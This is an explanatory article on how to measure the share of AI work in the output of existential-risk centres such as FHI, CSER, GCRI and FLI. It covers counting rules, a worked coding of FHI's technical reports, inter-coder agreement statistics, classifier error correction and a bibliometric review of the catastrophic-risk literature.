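# How Much of Existential-Risk Centres' Output Has Gone to AI Since 2012

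## The centres and the claim that they turned to AI

Since 2005 a handful of organisations have worked on the full range of threats that could end human civilisation or cripple it for good, including nuclear war, engineered pandemics, climate change and artificial intelligence (AI). Four are well known: the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) in the United States, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, and the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which launched at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). A common claim is that they have drifted from this wide subject towards AI, first around 2015 and again after 2022. No published series tracks the output of all four by topic, so checking the claim means counting papers, posts, grants and public statements from the centres' own records.

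### Existential and global catastrophic risk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002. *Existential Risk*, a later paper, cites his article in defining the term as anything that threatens the premature extinction of intelligent life from Earth, or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. "Global catastrophic risk" became common after a 2008 book that Bostrom edited with Milan Ćirković. *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025) gives its usual meaning as the risk that a significant fraction of all people die, or that well-being falls significantly across the world.

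"Global catastrophe" is a wider term than "existential catastrophe". A nuclear war that killed two billion people and left the survivors able to rebuild would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one. A permanent worldwide dictatorship could be existential even if humanity survived. Philosophers still disagree about exactly what counts as existential. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) asks, among other things, whether the loss that matters is a loss of potential or of expected value. CSER counts the collapse of civilisation alongside extinction. These differences matter little for counting work on AI, since whether a paper is about AI doesn't depend on the definition used.

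The four centres are unusual in addressing several existential risks. Feder (2026), in *Multidisciplinary teams seek ways to mitigate existential threats*, counts only a handful of such centres and notes that most organisations in this area focus on one risk, such as climate change or nuclear war. S. M. Amadae, CSER's director, defended the broad approach to Feder by arguing, for example, that a volcanic eruption, climate change and a nuclear winter can all cut the food supply, so one set of preparations may help against all of them.

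### The four centres

Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), the oldest of the centres, at Oxford in 2005, initially for three years. He brought together philosophers, computer scientists, mathematicians and economists. By its own account, FHI worked on existential risk, AI safety and AI governance, but also on human enhancement, moral uncertainty, forecasting and the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. It produced journal papers, technical reports and books, including Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) and Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020).

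*Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024) is an insider's history of the institute (FHI), and Sandberg warns that it is neither unbiased nor complete. In its early years, he writes, FHI had only three salaried researchers besides the director, and its first major project, funded by the European Union, was on the ethics of improving human abilities. He dates the pivot to AI to January 2011, four years before the first step in the usual account. Staff numbers peaked at around 40 shortly before the Covid-19 pandemic. The Faculty of Philosophy, which FHI belonged to, froze the institute's hiring and fundraising in 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. FHI closed on 16 April 2024. Sandberg blames faculty bureaucracy, which is the institute's side of the dispute. As of 2026, an archive website remains, and former staff carry on parts of the work elsewhere.

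GCRI has always been much smaller. Seth Baum and Tony Barrett founded it as a nonprofit think tank in late 2011, according to Futurism's *These Researchers Want to Prepare Us for the Post-Apocalypse*. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute says the two met at a Society for Risk Analysis conference. Their training shows in the institute's work, which includes models of the probability of nuclear war, designs for refuges that could outlast a catastrophe, and maps of the ways a superintelligent AI could cause one. *Global Catastrophic Risk Institute 2018 2019 updates*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that in 2018 the institute published six research papers and ran an outreach project to the US Congress on AI and national security, with about 1.5 full-time workers and a budget of around $140,000.

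The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute ended 2024 with what Baum called its "smallest team ever", after Barrett took a job in the US government and moved to an advisory role. It was still publishing in 2026. On his website, Baum (2026) lists seven articles on democracy and global catastrophic risk from April 2025 to July 2026, and three commentaries on AI from the same period. He also lists a symposium on world peace (March 2026) and a report on how armed forces affect catastrophic risk (August 2026). Baum chose what to list, so this is not a count of the institute's output, but it fits poorly with the idea that everyone in the field now writes about AI.

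The astronomer Martin Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge in 2012. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, until then FHI's administrator, became its first executive director, and Sandberg calls the two centres "sibling institutes". CSER had few researchers at first, and its first postdoctoral staff started in September 2015, according to its *About us* page. The centre works on biological risks, environmental risks, risks from AI and the management of extreme technological risk in general. Its staff write papers and reports, and have run more than thirty workshops for academics, officials and companies.

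The Institute for Technology and Humanity's *About* records that CSER has shared a home with two AI centres in the new Cambridge institute since November 2023, but in 2026 the centre still presents itself as broader than AI. Amadae, who became director in 2025, is an expert on nuclear security, and the University of Cambridge's *Nuclear weapons are back in the headlines* announced a free textbook on nuclear weapons that she wrote with colleagues. Feder reports that the centre launched a master's degree in global risk and resilience in 2025, that its first class of about 30 students from 14 countries graduated in July 2026, and that a doctoral programme will take its first students in autumn 2027. C2D3's *CSER's Cambridge Conference on Catastrophic Risk* (2026), a notice from elsewhere in the university, lists sessions on climate breakdown, on technology and AI, and on health security. The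 director's specialism and the conference programme show that the centre has not rebranded itself as an AI institute, but they are weak evidence about the topics of its thirty or forty papers a year.

Unlike the other centres, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) supports research mainly by paying others to do it. Its other work consists of lobbying, conferences, open letters and films. Its founders, including the MIT cosmologist Max Tegmark, launched it in May 2014. According to its *About us* page, volunteers ran it at first, and it now has more than 20 full-time staff, most of them in teams for policy, public outreach and grantmaking.

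Some of that work has concerned other risks. The Future of Life Institute's *Our history* lists a campaign that gathered 3,700 scientists from 100 countries in support of the 2017 United Nations treaty against nuclear weapons, and a simulation of a nuclear war between the United States and Russia that the institute published in June 2023. It also lists two short films about weapons that choose their own targets, *Slaughterbots* (2017) and its 2021 sequel, which concern both AI and warfare. The institute's current statement of purpose, *Our mission*, names four priorities: advanced AI, militarised AI, nuclear war and "new pro-social platforms". It lists climate change, biological risk and biodiversity as further topics.

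Because of this difference, no single count fits all four centres. Papers are a fair measure of output at FHI, CSER and GCRI. FLI's output has to be judged mainly by its grants and public statements, because a count of papers would miss nearly all of it.

### Bodies that serve as comparisons

ALLFED, the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, is a nonprofit that works on keeping people fed after the largest catastrophes. Sandberg sat on its board. Its subject hardly varies and it does little work on AI, so it can be used to check a method of counting AI work. A method that found a steep rise even at ALLFED would probably be picking up a change in vocabulary.

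By contrast, two bodies that grew out of the broad centres deal only with AI. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) started as a programme inside FHI, in 2017 according to Sandberg, and left the university in 2021 to escape the faculty's restrictions. Its director, Ben Garfinkel, wrote in GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), at the start of 2026, that it was ten years old, which puts its founding about a year earlier. GovAI's research staff grew from 11 to 17 during 2025, after FHI had closed.

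The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence opened at Cambridge in 2016 with a £10 million grant from the Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity. The University of Cambridge's *The future of intelligence* credits the winning proposal in part to Ó hÉigeartaigh, then at CSER, who said the new centre would build on CSER's work on high-level AI and set it in a broader context. The Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Our Research* describes the centre's present remit as ranging from the transparency of algorithms to automated warfare and machine consciousness. Any sensible count would put the AI share of both bodies' output near 100 per cent in every year, so neither can show a turn to AI. They matter because they took in work that might otherwise have stayed at FHI or CSER.

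Feder also describes two younger American groups with broad remits, the Existential Risk Laboratory at the University of Chicago and the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative. In her account, the Chicago group mainly teaches and runs student fellowships. Its summer programme began only in 2022, which leaves too short a record to test either step.

### The claim and its dates

People who say that the centres turned to AI usually point to the same few events.

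| Date | Event | Who was behind it |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*, a bestseller on the danger of AI that far exceeds human abilities | FHI |
| 2–5 January 2015 | A conference in Puerto Rico brings AI researchers together with economists, lawyers and ethicists, and leads to an open letter on safe and beneficial AI | FLI, with help from CSER |
| 2015 | The first FLI grant programme pays for research on AI safety | FLI |
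| November 2022 | ChatGPT brings conversational AI to a mass public | OpenAI |
| March 2023 | An open letter calls for a pause in training AI systems larger than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time | FLI |

Of these, only ChatGPT came from outside the four centres, which makes it the cleaner test. The others are the centres' own output, so they are hard to treat as causes of a change in that output. Sandberg relates that Bostrom began a book on existential risk in 2009, found that the chapter on AI kept growing, and ended up with a separate monograph, *Superintelligence*. By the time it appeared, FHI had been hiring for AI safety for three years. The book may still have influenced other centres or their funders, but at FHI it came late in the shift.

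The centres' founding and closing dates also limit what their records can show. Detecting a turn to AI around 2015 requires a record from before 2015. FHI has ten years of one and GCRI has three full years. FLI was less than eight months old when the Puerto Rico conference opened, and CSER hired its first postdoctoral researchers eight months after the conference, so if their later work leans towards AI, they may have started that way rather than changed course. For a turn after 2022, FHI has the shortest record, because it closed less than eighteen months after ChatGPT's release and its hiring freeze was already in its third year by then. CSER, FLI and GCRI all have more than three years of activity since the release. Only GCRI has several full years both before 2015 and after ChatGPT's release, but it also has the least output to count.

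### What an AI share measures

All the counts use the AI share, which is the fraction of a centre's output in a given year that counts as work on AI. Each share covers one kind of output, so AI papers are divided by all papers, and dollars for AI work by all dollars.

| | Papers on AI | Other papers | All papers | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting year | 4 | 16 | 20 | 20% |
| Later year, if the centre grows | 12 | 24 | 36 | 33% |
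| Later year, if the centre shrinks | 4 | 8 | 12 | 33% |

At both centres, AI's share of papers has risen from a fifth to a third. At the growing centre, work on other risks, such as pandemics and nuclear war, has also risen by half, from 16 papers to 24. At the shrinking centre, the number of AI papers has not changed, and work on other risks has halved. Saying that "the centre turned to AI" would be loose in the first case and wrong in the second, where the more pressing question is what happened to the other work. Every share therefore needs the raw counts beside it.

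Both patterns could occur here. FHI grew for a decade, then lost people for four years under the freeze, and its AI governance team, the largest, left in 2021. All else equal, that departure lowers FHI's AI share from then on, though the same people continued the same kind of work under another name. Shares can also change sharply when a centre publishes few papers. GCRI published six in 2018, so reclassifying one as AI or non-AI changes that year's share by 17 percentage points, more than the whole rise in the imaginary example.

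## Deciding which work counts as work on AI

To calculate an AI share, a coder (the person sorting the items) has to decide whether each paper, grant or post is about AI. Most cases are easy, such as a paper on volcanic eruptions or Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. But centres that study many risks produce a good deal of work that is harder to classify, such as general theories of risk that use AI as their main example. A small centre's share can depend on how the coder treats such work.

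### Three counting rules

Under the main-topic rule, an item counts as AI work only if AI is its main subject. This rule comes closest to what people mean when they say that a centre "works on AI", and it excludes papers that mention AI only in passing, such as a paper on pandemics with a remark about chatbots. However, the coder has to judge each paper's main subject, and some papers have two subjects of equal weight.

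The any-mention rule counts an item if it deals with AI at all. It requires less judgement than a main-topic count and captures the spread of AI into general work, which a main-topic count misses. But it favours longer items, because a book or an annual report is far more likely than a short article to deal with AI somewhere. The share also rises if AI becomes a stock example across a whole field, even though nobody has changed subject. A conference name in the list of references should not count as dealing with AI, though a computer search for "AI" would find it.

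Divided credit splits an item among its topics, so a paper on AI in nuclear command might give half a point to AI and half to nuclear war. The advantage is that the shares of all topics add up to 100 per cent, whereas under the any-mention rule the paper counts in full for both topics and the shares add up to more. But the fractions are conventions, since nobody can show that a paper is 50 per cent about AI rather than 40. The totals are also ambiguous, because seven points could mean seven papers wholly on AI or fourteen split evenly between AI and something else.

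It makes sense to report a range. The main-topic rule, with every doubtful item excluded, gives the lower bound, and the any-mention rule, with every doubtful item included, gives the upper bound. Divided credit can give a middle figure, but it is a poor substitute for the range because it hides how much of the total depends on mixed cases.

The rule also has to stay the same from year to year. Comparing a strict count for 2013 with a loose one for 2023 would make a centre appear to have turned to AI even if it hadn't. If both the strict lower bound and the loose upper bound rise, the centre has very probably moved towards AI. If only the upper bound rises, it is more likely that its staff mention AI more often while writing about other things, which is a weaker finding.

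### A worked example: FHI's technical reports

The Future of Humanity Institute's *Archived Papers*, a page on the institute's archive website, lists the 21 technical reports that FHI numbered and issued itself, from 2012-1 to 2024-1. They don't measure FHI's output as a whole, because FHI describes them as too brief, too technical or too far from mainstream interest for a journal, and its books and many dozens of other papers came out elsewhere. But the list is short and complete, which makes it useful for testing the rules.

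Six of the reports are about AI by title:

- *Racing to the Precipice: a Model of Artificial Intelligence Development* (2013-1)
- *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, on safe access to "superintelligent problem-solving capabilities" (2015-3)
- *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2016-1)
- *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (2018-2)
- *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019-1)
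- *QNRs: Toward Language for Intelligent Machines* (2021-3)

Six out of 21 is 29 per cent. Even this figure is uncertain, since the title of 2018-2 would also suit a psychology paper that used machine learning as a tool. Without that paper, the share is 24 per cent.

Several other titles are ambiguous. *Indefinite survival through backup copies* (Sandberg and Armstrong, 2012) is a piece of probability theory, though its title suggests minds stored on computers. It models an entity, which could be a person or a body of information, that has a fixed chance µ of destruction in each period. If the entity has N copies whose fates are independent, the chance of losing all of them in the same period is µᴺ. If N never grows, destruction is certain in the long run. If N grows with the logarithm of time, and the base of the logarithm is smaller than 1/µ, the chance of surviving for ever stays above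 zero. The text mentions neither AI nor digital minds, so the report scores zero under every rule.

Anthropic decision theory also scores zero, though a careless search would count it as AI work. *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong 2011), which FHI issued as report 2017-1, deals with choices that depend on the chooser's existence. In its main example, Sleeping Beauty wakes once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, with no memory of the first waking. Each time, she can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin fell tails. Armstrong works out that she should pay up to £2/3 if she adds up the gains from all her wakings, but only up to £1/2 if she averages them. He then applies the theory to the doomsday argument, statistical reasoning that makes early human extinction look likely.

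None of this concerns AI. But Armstrong thanks the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in his acknowledgements and cites the proceedings of a conference on uncertainty in AI, so a full-text search would flag the report. He also mentions an agent devoted to making paperclips, a familiar image from writing on AI risk, alongside agents devoted to shareholder value or to awaiting the Messiah. Armstrong (2016) argues in report 2012-2, *Anthropics*, that philosophers put too much weight on probabilities in problems of this kind, and that report also counts as zero.

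The hardest case is report 2015-2. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, sets out to say how people should time their work against existential risks of any kind. His chief claim is that, other things being equal, they should prefer earlier work and risks that might arrive early. The title doesn't mention AI, and the abstract introduces it as "a major application". In the body, however, nearly everything is about AI. He compares safety work that assumes AI will arrive within twenty years with work that assumes it will arrive in the fifty years after that, and multiplies three ratios, each a median of estimates by FHI researchers:

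- how probable early arrival is compared with late arrival (0.22)
- how useful today's work would be in each case (1.5)
- how much more effort the later problem will eventually receive (10)

The product is about 3.3, so on this model extra work on the early scenario is worth roughly three times as much as extra work on the later one. A second model, which counts only how work attracts more work, gives 0.66, so on that model extra work on the later scenario is worth more. Cotton-Barratt says he chose AI to be concrete and because the question matters. In the appendix he restates the models for two unnamed risks, A and B.

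A strict coder would say AI is not the report's principal subject, since the chief claim covers every existential risk. A more generous coder would say it is, since all the numbers and most of the pages are about AI. The answer also depends on what the coder reads. The Future of Humanity Institute's summary of the report on its website did not mention AI, so anyone coding from titles or from that summary would record no AI under any of the three rules.

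AI is plainly an illustration in report 2022-1, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022). The report proposes a method for forecasting tournaments on questions that won't have an answer for decades. Teams of strong forecasters predict each other's judgements, which the organisers can score within days. The method would work for any risk, and the examples include nuclear war, engineered pandemics and climate policy. The most detailed example is a tree of forecasts about AI, which runs from its skill at software engineering in 2030, through economic growth in 2045, to an existential catastrophe from AI by 2070. The report contrasts this with a deliberately useless tree that starts with whether the Red Sox win the World Series. It counts as work on AI if any mention is enough, but not if AI has to be the main topic.

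Two more reports belong in the doubtful group. *Happiness and industry 4.0* (Sandberg and Jedlovszky, 2022) starts from talk of a "fourth industrial revolution" and the digital transformation behind it, which often but not always involves AI. Karger and colleagues, for example, use the same phrase for a future in which rapid advances in AI disrupt office work. It is safest to count the report in the upper bound but not the lower. Sandberg's history of FHI, the last report on the list, counts under the any-mention rule because it describes the institute's pivot to AI.

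The table gives half a point to Cotton-Barratt's report and a quarter to each report in which AI is one theme among several. The last eight reports, which cover subjects such as space settlement, insurance and biological security, were scored by their titles alone.

| Reports | Main-topic rule | Any-mention rule | Divided credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The six with AI in the title | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Backup copies (2012-1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
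| Anthropic reasoning (2012-2, 2017-1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Allocating risk mitigation (2015-2) | 0, or 1 if generous | 1 | ½ |
| Judgments of existential risk (2022-1) | 0 | 1 | ¼ |
| Happiness and Industry 4.0 (2022-3) | 0 | 0 or 1 | 0 or ¼ |
| History of FHI (2024-1) | 0 | 1 | ¼ |
| The other eight | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total out of 21** | **6 or 7** | **9 or 10** | **7 or 7¼** |
| **AI share** | **29% or 33%** | **43% or 48%** | **33% or 35%** |

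So the same 21 reports give an AI share of anywhere from 29 to 48 per cent. The upper figure could be higher, because any of the last eight might include a few pages on AI.

The choice of rule also affects the apparent trend. Only four of the reports have numbers from before 2015, and one of them (25 per cent) is about AI under either rule. Of the 17 from 2015 onwards, five (29 per cent) are about AI by main topic and eight or nine (47 or 53 per cent) by any mention. AI's share therefore stays roughly flat when reports are counted by main topic and roughly doubles when they are counted by any mention. Four reports are far too few to support either conclusion, but the two rules could also give different trends on a longer list.

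Some papers also have more than one possible date. Armstrong first posted his anthropic decision theory in October 2011, and FHI issued it in September 2017. A library catalogue dates the companion report to 2016, but its FHI report number indicates 2012. Each falls before or after 2015 depending on which date the coder uses. Neither is about AI, but both count towards the total used to calculate AI's share of output.

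Below the numbered reports, the same archive page lists 13 further papers from the Future of Humanity Institute's old website, dated 2013 to 2021. Six of them (46 per cent) are about AI, though two of the six have titles that only a specialist would recognise as such, one on "off-policy Monte Carlo agents" and one on "quantilization", a way of stopping an AI system from pursuing its goal to extremes. The share is 29 per cent among the numbered reports and 35 per cent (12 of 34) across both lists. Whether a paper received a number was an administrative accident, so neither list can represent the institute's output.

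### The hard types

The most common problem is work that combines AI with another risk, and it has probably become more common. For example, the Federation of American Scientists' *AI x Global Risk Nexus Project* (2025) studies what happens when AI enters fields that are already dangerous. Between June 2025 and March 2026, the project produced six workshop memos on AI in connection with nuclear command, military integration, biological risks, artificial general intelligence, cyber risk and nuclear risks. All six count under the any-mention rule. Under a strict main-topic rule, perhaps only the memo on general intelligence counts, which makes the AI share 17 per cent. Under divided credit, if the other five memos get half a point each, the share is 58 per cent.

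Divided credit is most useful for work that covers both AI and another risk. Asking whether the work would exist without AI doesn't settle these cases, because a memo on AI and nuclear command would not exist without AI, but it would not exist without nuclear weapons either. A study that prefers the main-topic rule should put mixed work in a separate column, because an increase in papers on AI and biology is different both from an increase in papers on AI alone and from a loss of interest in biology.

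General theory should be classified by its content rather than its author's motives. A philosopher may develop a theory of risk because of worries about AI and never mention AI in the paper, but motives are hard to establish, and a coder who already believes that a centre turned to AI will find such motives everywhere. Decision theory, the study of what it is rational to choose, should therefore count as AI only when the author applies it to AI systems. Armstrong's theory would not count on this rule. He describes it as the anthropic version of functional decision theory, and cites a paper on functional decision theory from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a body that studies the risks of advanced AI, but he wrote about coins and coupons, and his results hold for any chooser.

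Among work on digital minds, research on whether AI systems could be conscious is plainly about AI, but research on brain emulation (copying a human brain into software) is harder to place. FHI's archive includes a 2014 model by Sandberg of how emulation might develop. An emulated mind would run on a computer without anyone having designed its intelligence, so the term AI fits it awkwardly. Emulation research is best counted only in the upper bound.

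Near-term AI ethics, the study of matters such as biased or opaque algorithms, counts as work on AI under all three rules, but it may have nothing to do with existential risk. If a centre replaced papers on pandemics with papers on fair hiring software, its AI share would rise while its work on catastrophe shrank. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence works on both near-term ethics and catastrophic risk. A second label for whether the AI work concerns catastrophic harm would take the coder little effort and prevent much misreading.

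Finally, researchers use AI as a tool. If a team trains a program to sort thousands of abstracts about volcanoes, the resulting paper is about volcanoes and shouldn't count under the main-topic rule. Under the any-mention rule, whoever does the study has to decide in advance whether describing the program counts as dealing with AI. It's better to decide that it doesn't, because otherwise the count will rise as such software spreads through science.

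### Agreement between coders

Classifying the work takes so many judgement calls that one person's count is hard to trust. Two people therefore usually code the same items separately, under the same written rules, and compare their results. The simplest comparison is raw agreement, the fraction of items that both labelled the same way.

Suppose that one coder marks 6 of 21 reports as AI, and the other marks the same 6 and 3 more. They agree on 18 of the 21, which is 86 per cent. That flatters them, because two people who labelled at random would also agree fairly often. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

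κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement depends on how often each coder uses each label. The first coder labels 6 of the 21 reports "AI" and the second labels 9, so by chance both would say "AI" 12 per cent of the time (0.286 × 0.429) and "not AI" 41 per cent of the time (0.714 × 0.571). Expected chance agreement is therefore 53 per cent. Observed agreement is 0.857, so kappa is (0.857 − 0.531) / (1 − 0.531), or about 0.70. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

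The correction for chance matters most where AI is rare, as it is at ALLFED, the food-security body that serves as a check on the counts. If one coder marked 2 of 21 papers as AI and the other marked 3, with only one in common, they would again agree on 18 of the 21, but nearly all of those would be papers that obviously have nothing to do with AI. Chance agreement would now be 79 per cent, and kappa would fall to about 0.32.

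Two coders can reach an acceptable kappa and still report very different AI shares. In the first example, the shares are 29 and 43 per cent. In all three disagreements, only the second coder counted the item as AI, so that coder is using a looser definition. A study should therefore print each coder's share beside the kappa, and the coders should discuss the items on which they differed, tighten the written rules and code a fresh batch. Hiding the year of each item also helps, because a coder who has heard that the centres turned to AI in 2015 may lean towards "AI" for a doubtful paper from 2016.

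### Hand coding, keyword lists and language models

Hand coding is slow but feasible for these centres. At thirty or forty papers a year, CSER produces 300 to 400 papers in a decade, which two people can sort by reading abstracts and checking the full text when an abstract leaves doubt. GCRI's output is smaller. Automatic methods are necessary only for much larger collections, such as all published literature on catastrophic risk, where researchers can also group papers by the references they share.

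The simplest automatic method is to search for keywords from a list. *Artificial intelligence adoption in the physical sciences, natural sciences, life sciences* (Hajkowicz, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) searched the titles, abstracts and keywords of 137 million publications from 1960 to 2021 for 214 phrases. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) had drawn up the phrases with text mining and a panel of experts. About 3.1 million publications contained at least one of them. The method is transparent and takes little work, and anyone can repeat it.

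The results depend heavily on which list of phrases is used. Hajkowicz and colleagues compared the OECD's 214 phrases with another research team's list and found exact matches for only 25, possible matches for 76 and none for 113. They attribute the difference to the OECD list's coverage of subfields such as computer vision and pattern recognition. Neither list is wrong, but they would give different AI shares.

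FHI's reports show the problem on a small scale. Searching the 21 titles for "artificial intelligence", "AI" and "machine learning" finds only four of the six reports on AI, which lowers the AI share to 19 per cent. It misses the two whose titles use "superintelligent" and "intelligent machines". Searching full texts would bring in Armstrong's report because of a conference title in its references. Searching abstracts is a fair compromise and would catch Cotton-Barratt's report, but it would not show whether AI was the main topic or one application.

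The larger danger for a study of trends is that AI vocabulary has spread across research fields. Hajkowicz and colleagues found that the share of all publications related to AI stayed under 1 per cent until 1995, then reached 3 per cent by 2017 and 5.3 per cent by 2021. In dentistry the share grew 1.9 times between 2020 and 2021 alone, because dentists started using AI, which is not the kind of work on AI that matters for these centres. A keyword count for a centre that works on catastrophic risk would pick up the same general rise, so the result means little without a comparison group.

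A researcher can give a language model the written rule and the text of an abstract and ask for a label. Unlike a keyword list, the model can in principle apply the main-topic rule, because it processes the whole passage and not just single phrases. But like any other coder, it can't label a work reliably from too little text, and FHI's web summary of Cotton-Barratt's report doesn't show that the report is mostly about AI. Changing the wording of the instructions or the version of the model can also change the labels. Matching labels from two runs of the same model show only that it is consistent, because it may make the same mistake both times.

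Good performance on other documents is therefore weak evidence that a model will label the centres' papers accurately, so the model needs to be tested on those papers. Two people code a random sample drawn from early and late years, and the researcher compares the model's labels with theirs, calculating kappa as if the model were a third coder. The comparison also shows whether the model counts too many or too few papers as AI work, which matters a great deal for measuring change.

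A classifier that correctly labels 90 per cent of AI papers and 90 per cent of other papers can overstate AI's early share of a centre's output and understate its growth. If 10 per cent of the centre's papers are really about AI, the classifier labels 18 per cent as AI, made up of 9 points from AI papers and 9 from other papers it mislabelled. If the true share later rises to 40 per cent, the measured share is 42 per cent. The measured increase is then 24 points, although the true increase is 30.

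When the error rates are known, the researcher can undo this:

true share = (reported share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the fraction of AI papers the classifier catches, and specificity is the fraction of other papers it correctly leaves out. For the early period, the correction gives (0.18 + 0.9 − 1) / 0.8, or 10 per cent, which is the true share. The correction works for keyword lists as well as language models, but only if the error rates were measured on papers from the same period. A list of phrases from 2012 would miss much of the vocabulary of 2023, and a classifier that catches a smaller fraction of AI papers in one period than in another can hide a real shift towards AI or produce a false one.

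## AI's share of the published literature on catastrophic risk

A centre whose AI share rises may only be following its field, so a count for the whole field is a useful baseline. The 2025 review by Jehn and colleagues in *Earth System Dynamics* comes closest to supplying one. They describe it as the first systematic bibliometric analysis (a study of publication records and reference lists) of research on global catastrophic and existential risk. They found that AI accounts for about a quarter of the field's publications and has done so for years.

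### From 3,437 documents to ten clusters

On 3 July 2024, the team searched OpenAlex, a free catalogue of scholarly work, for documents containing "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk". The search covered titles, abstracts and, where available, full texts, and returned 3,437 documents. Many were not about threats to humanity, because authors in other fields also use "existential risk" for a threat to a patient or an industry. This is less of a problem with "global catastrophic risk", which hardly anyone outside the field uses.

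The team next sorted the documents by their reference lists, using bibliographic coupling, which treats two documents as similar if they cite the same works. Each shared reference strengthens the link between two documents, but the team divided its contribution by the number of documents in the collection that cite it. Suppose two papers cite Bostrom's 2002 article, which 200 documents cite, and a report that only four cite. The article adds 1/200, or 0.005, to the link, and the report adds 1/4, or 0.25. This weighting suits a field in which nearly everyone cites Bostrom, because such a common reference reveals little about a paper's subject.

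The program VOSviewer then grouped documents with strong links to each other into clusters. The team discarded documents that shared fewer than two references with the main group, and clusters of five documents or fewer. About half of the 3,437 documents had no connection to the main group. The researchers later looked through these by hand and discussed the important ones separately, but left them out of the clusters.

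Human judgement came in at the end. All nine authors read the titles and abstracts in each cluster and wrote their own descriptions before the group agreed on labels. They removed eight clusters that a majority thought irrelevant. After closer reading they removed three more, which contained very few relevant documents. That left 1,105 documents, about a third of the original search results, in ten clusters:

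- foundations (definitions and general theory)
- artificial intelligence
- climate change
- governance
- pandemics
- transhumanism, the project of using science to overcome human limitations
- global resilience and food security
- risk management and mitigation
- reasoning and risk
- emerging biotechnologies

### About a quarter, with no visible step

The literature grew from around 10 documents in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023. The number dipped in 2020, although scientific publishing as a whole did not. That year the pandemics cluster grew while every other cluster shrank or stayed the same size, and Jehn and colleagues suggest that researchers had moved to work on Covid-19.

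AI is the largest topic, closely followed by climate change. The team reports that "usually around a quarter" of each year's publications focus on AI. If that was true in both 2010 and 2023, the number of documents about AI rose about fifteenfold, from two or three to nearly forty, while AI's share hardly changed.

Jehn and colleagues also don't list a jump in AI among the main changes over time. The foundations and governance clusters dominated between 2000 and 2010. After that, they found that research spread more evenly and the proportions between clusters "stayed fairly similar". The three main changes they name are a steady decline in governance, the rise of pandemics in 2020, and the appearance of the food-security cluster in 2015. Food security, which is ALLFED's subject, was the only new cluster in 2015, the year of the supposed first turn to AI.

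However, the article later says that early work on existential risk gave major attention to AI and that "this has intensified over time". The two statements are compatible if the attention intensified before 2010, or if "intensified" refers to the number of AI papers and not their share. The article doesn't make clear which is the case, so readers could quote the two sentences in support of opposite claims about the field.

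AI's yearly shares appear in a chart in the supplement rather than in the main text. Jehn and colleagues have put their data and code in a public repository, so anyone can calculate the share for individual years, such as 2012 or 2023, from the same clusters. The early figures would be imprecise. If each paper has a 25 per cent chance of being about AI, the standard error of the share in a year with n papers is √(0.25 × 0.75 / n). With ten papers that is 14 percentage points, so chance alone could easily put the share anywhere between zero and a half. With 150 papers the usual range is 18 to 32 per cent. A doubling of AI's share would therefore be obvious in 2023 but could pass for noise in the early 2010s.

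The search, though, covers little of the period after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. It ended in July 2024, so 2023 is the only full year, and many of the papers that appeared in 2023 must have been written before the release. The finding that proportions stayed similar is mild evidence against a sudden change around 2015 in this literature, but almost no evidence about one after 2022.

### What the AI cluster contains

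Each document belongs to one cluster, as it would under a main-topic rule, but its references determine which one, so the clusters follow neither of the two main counting rules. The results are usually sensible. The journal version of *Racing to the Precipice*, one of FHI's technical reports on AI, is in the AI cluster. But Toby Ord's *The Precipice*, a general survey of existential risks, is grouped with the papers on food security. Jehn and colleagues guess that this is because the book and those papers both draw on many disciplines.

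Most documents in the AI cluster concern existential risk, but a substantial minority deal with near-term harms, such as errors by AI systems that governments use to make decisions, or with the ethics of digital minds. Some argue that AI systems should not have legal personhood. A few contend that the existential danger from AI is overstated and that biotechnology or nuclear weapons deserve the attention instead. The cluster's quarter share of the literature therefore overstates how much is about extinction by AI.

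According to Jehn and colleagues, essentially all the other clusters also discuss AI at least in part. The pandemics cluster has a paper on how biased AI systems can worsen inequality in health care during Covid-19. The governance cluster has a proposal for a universal peace treaty, meant partly to stop anyone from using a superintelligent AI for war. In the reasoning-and-risk cluster, most of the papers that address a particular danger are about AI or other technology. Jehn and colleagues don't say how many documents mention AI, but the share must be well above a quarter.

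Irrelevant documents have the opposite effect, because they add to the total but not to the AI count. The team found a number of them still in the transhumanism cluster, and most papers in the pandemics cluster use "existential risk" loosely to mean something very bad. If a year had 160 documents, 40 of them on AI, the AI share would be 25 per cent. Removing 20 irrelevant documents from the other 120 would raise it to 29 per cent.

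### What the search missed

The larger problem is that the search finds only documents that use one of two phrases. A technical paper on AI safety can be motivated entirely by fear of extinction and use neither. Much of this work also never reaches a journal. Jehn and colleagues point to the AI Alignment Forum, a website where researchers publish and discuss technical work. They also cite a 2022 survey by Kirchner and colleagues, who found that only a small fraction of the AI research they collected had gone through conventional academic channels.

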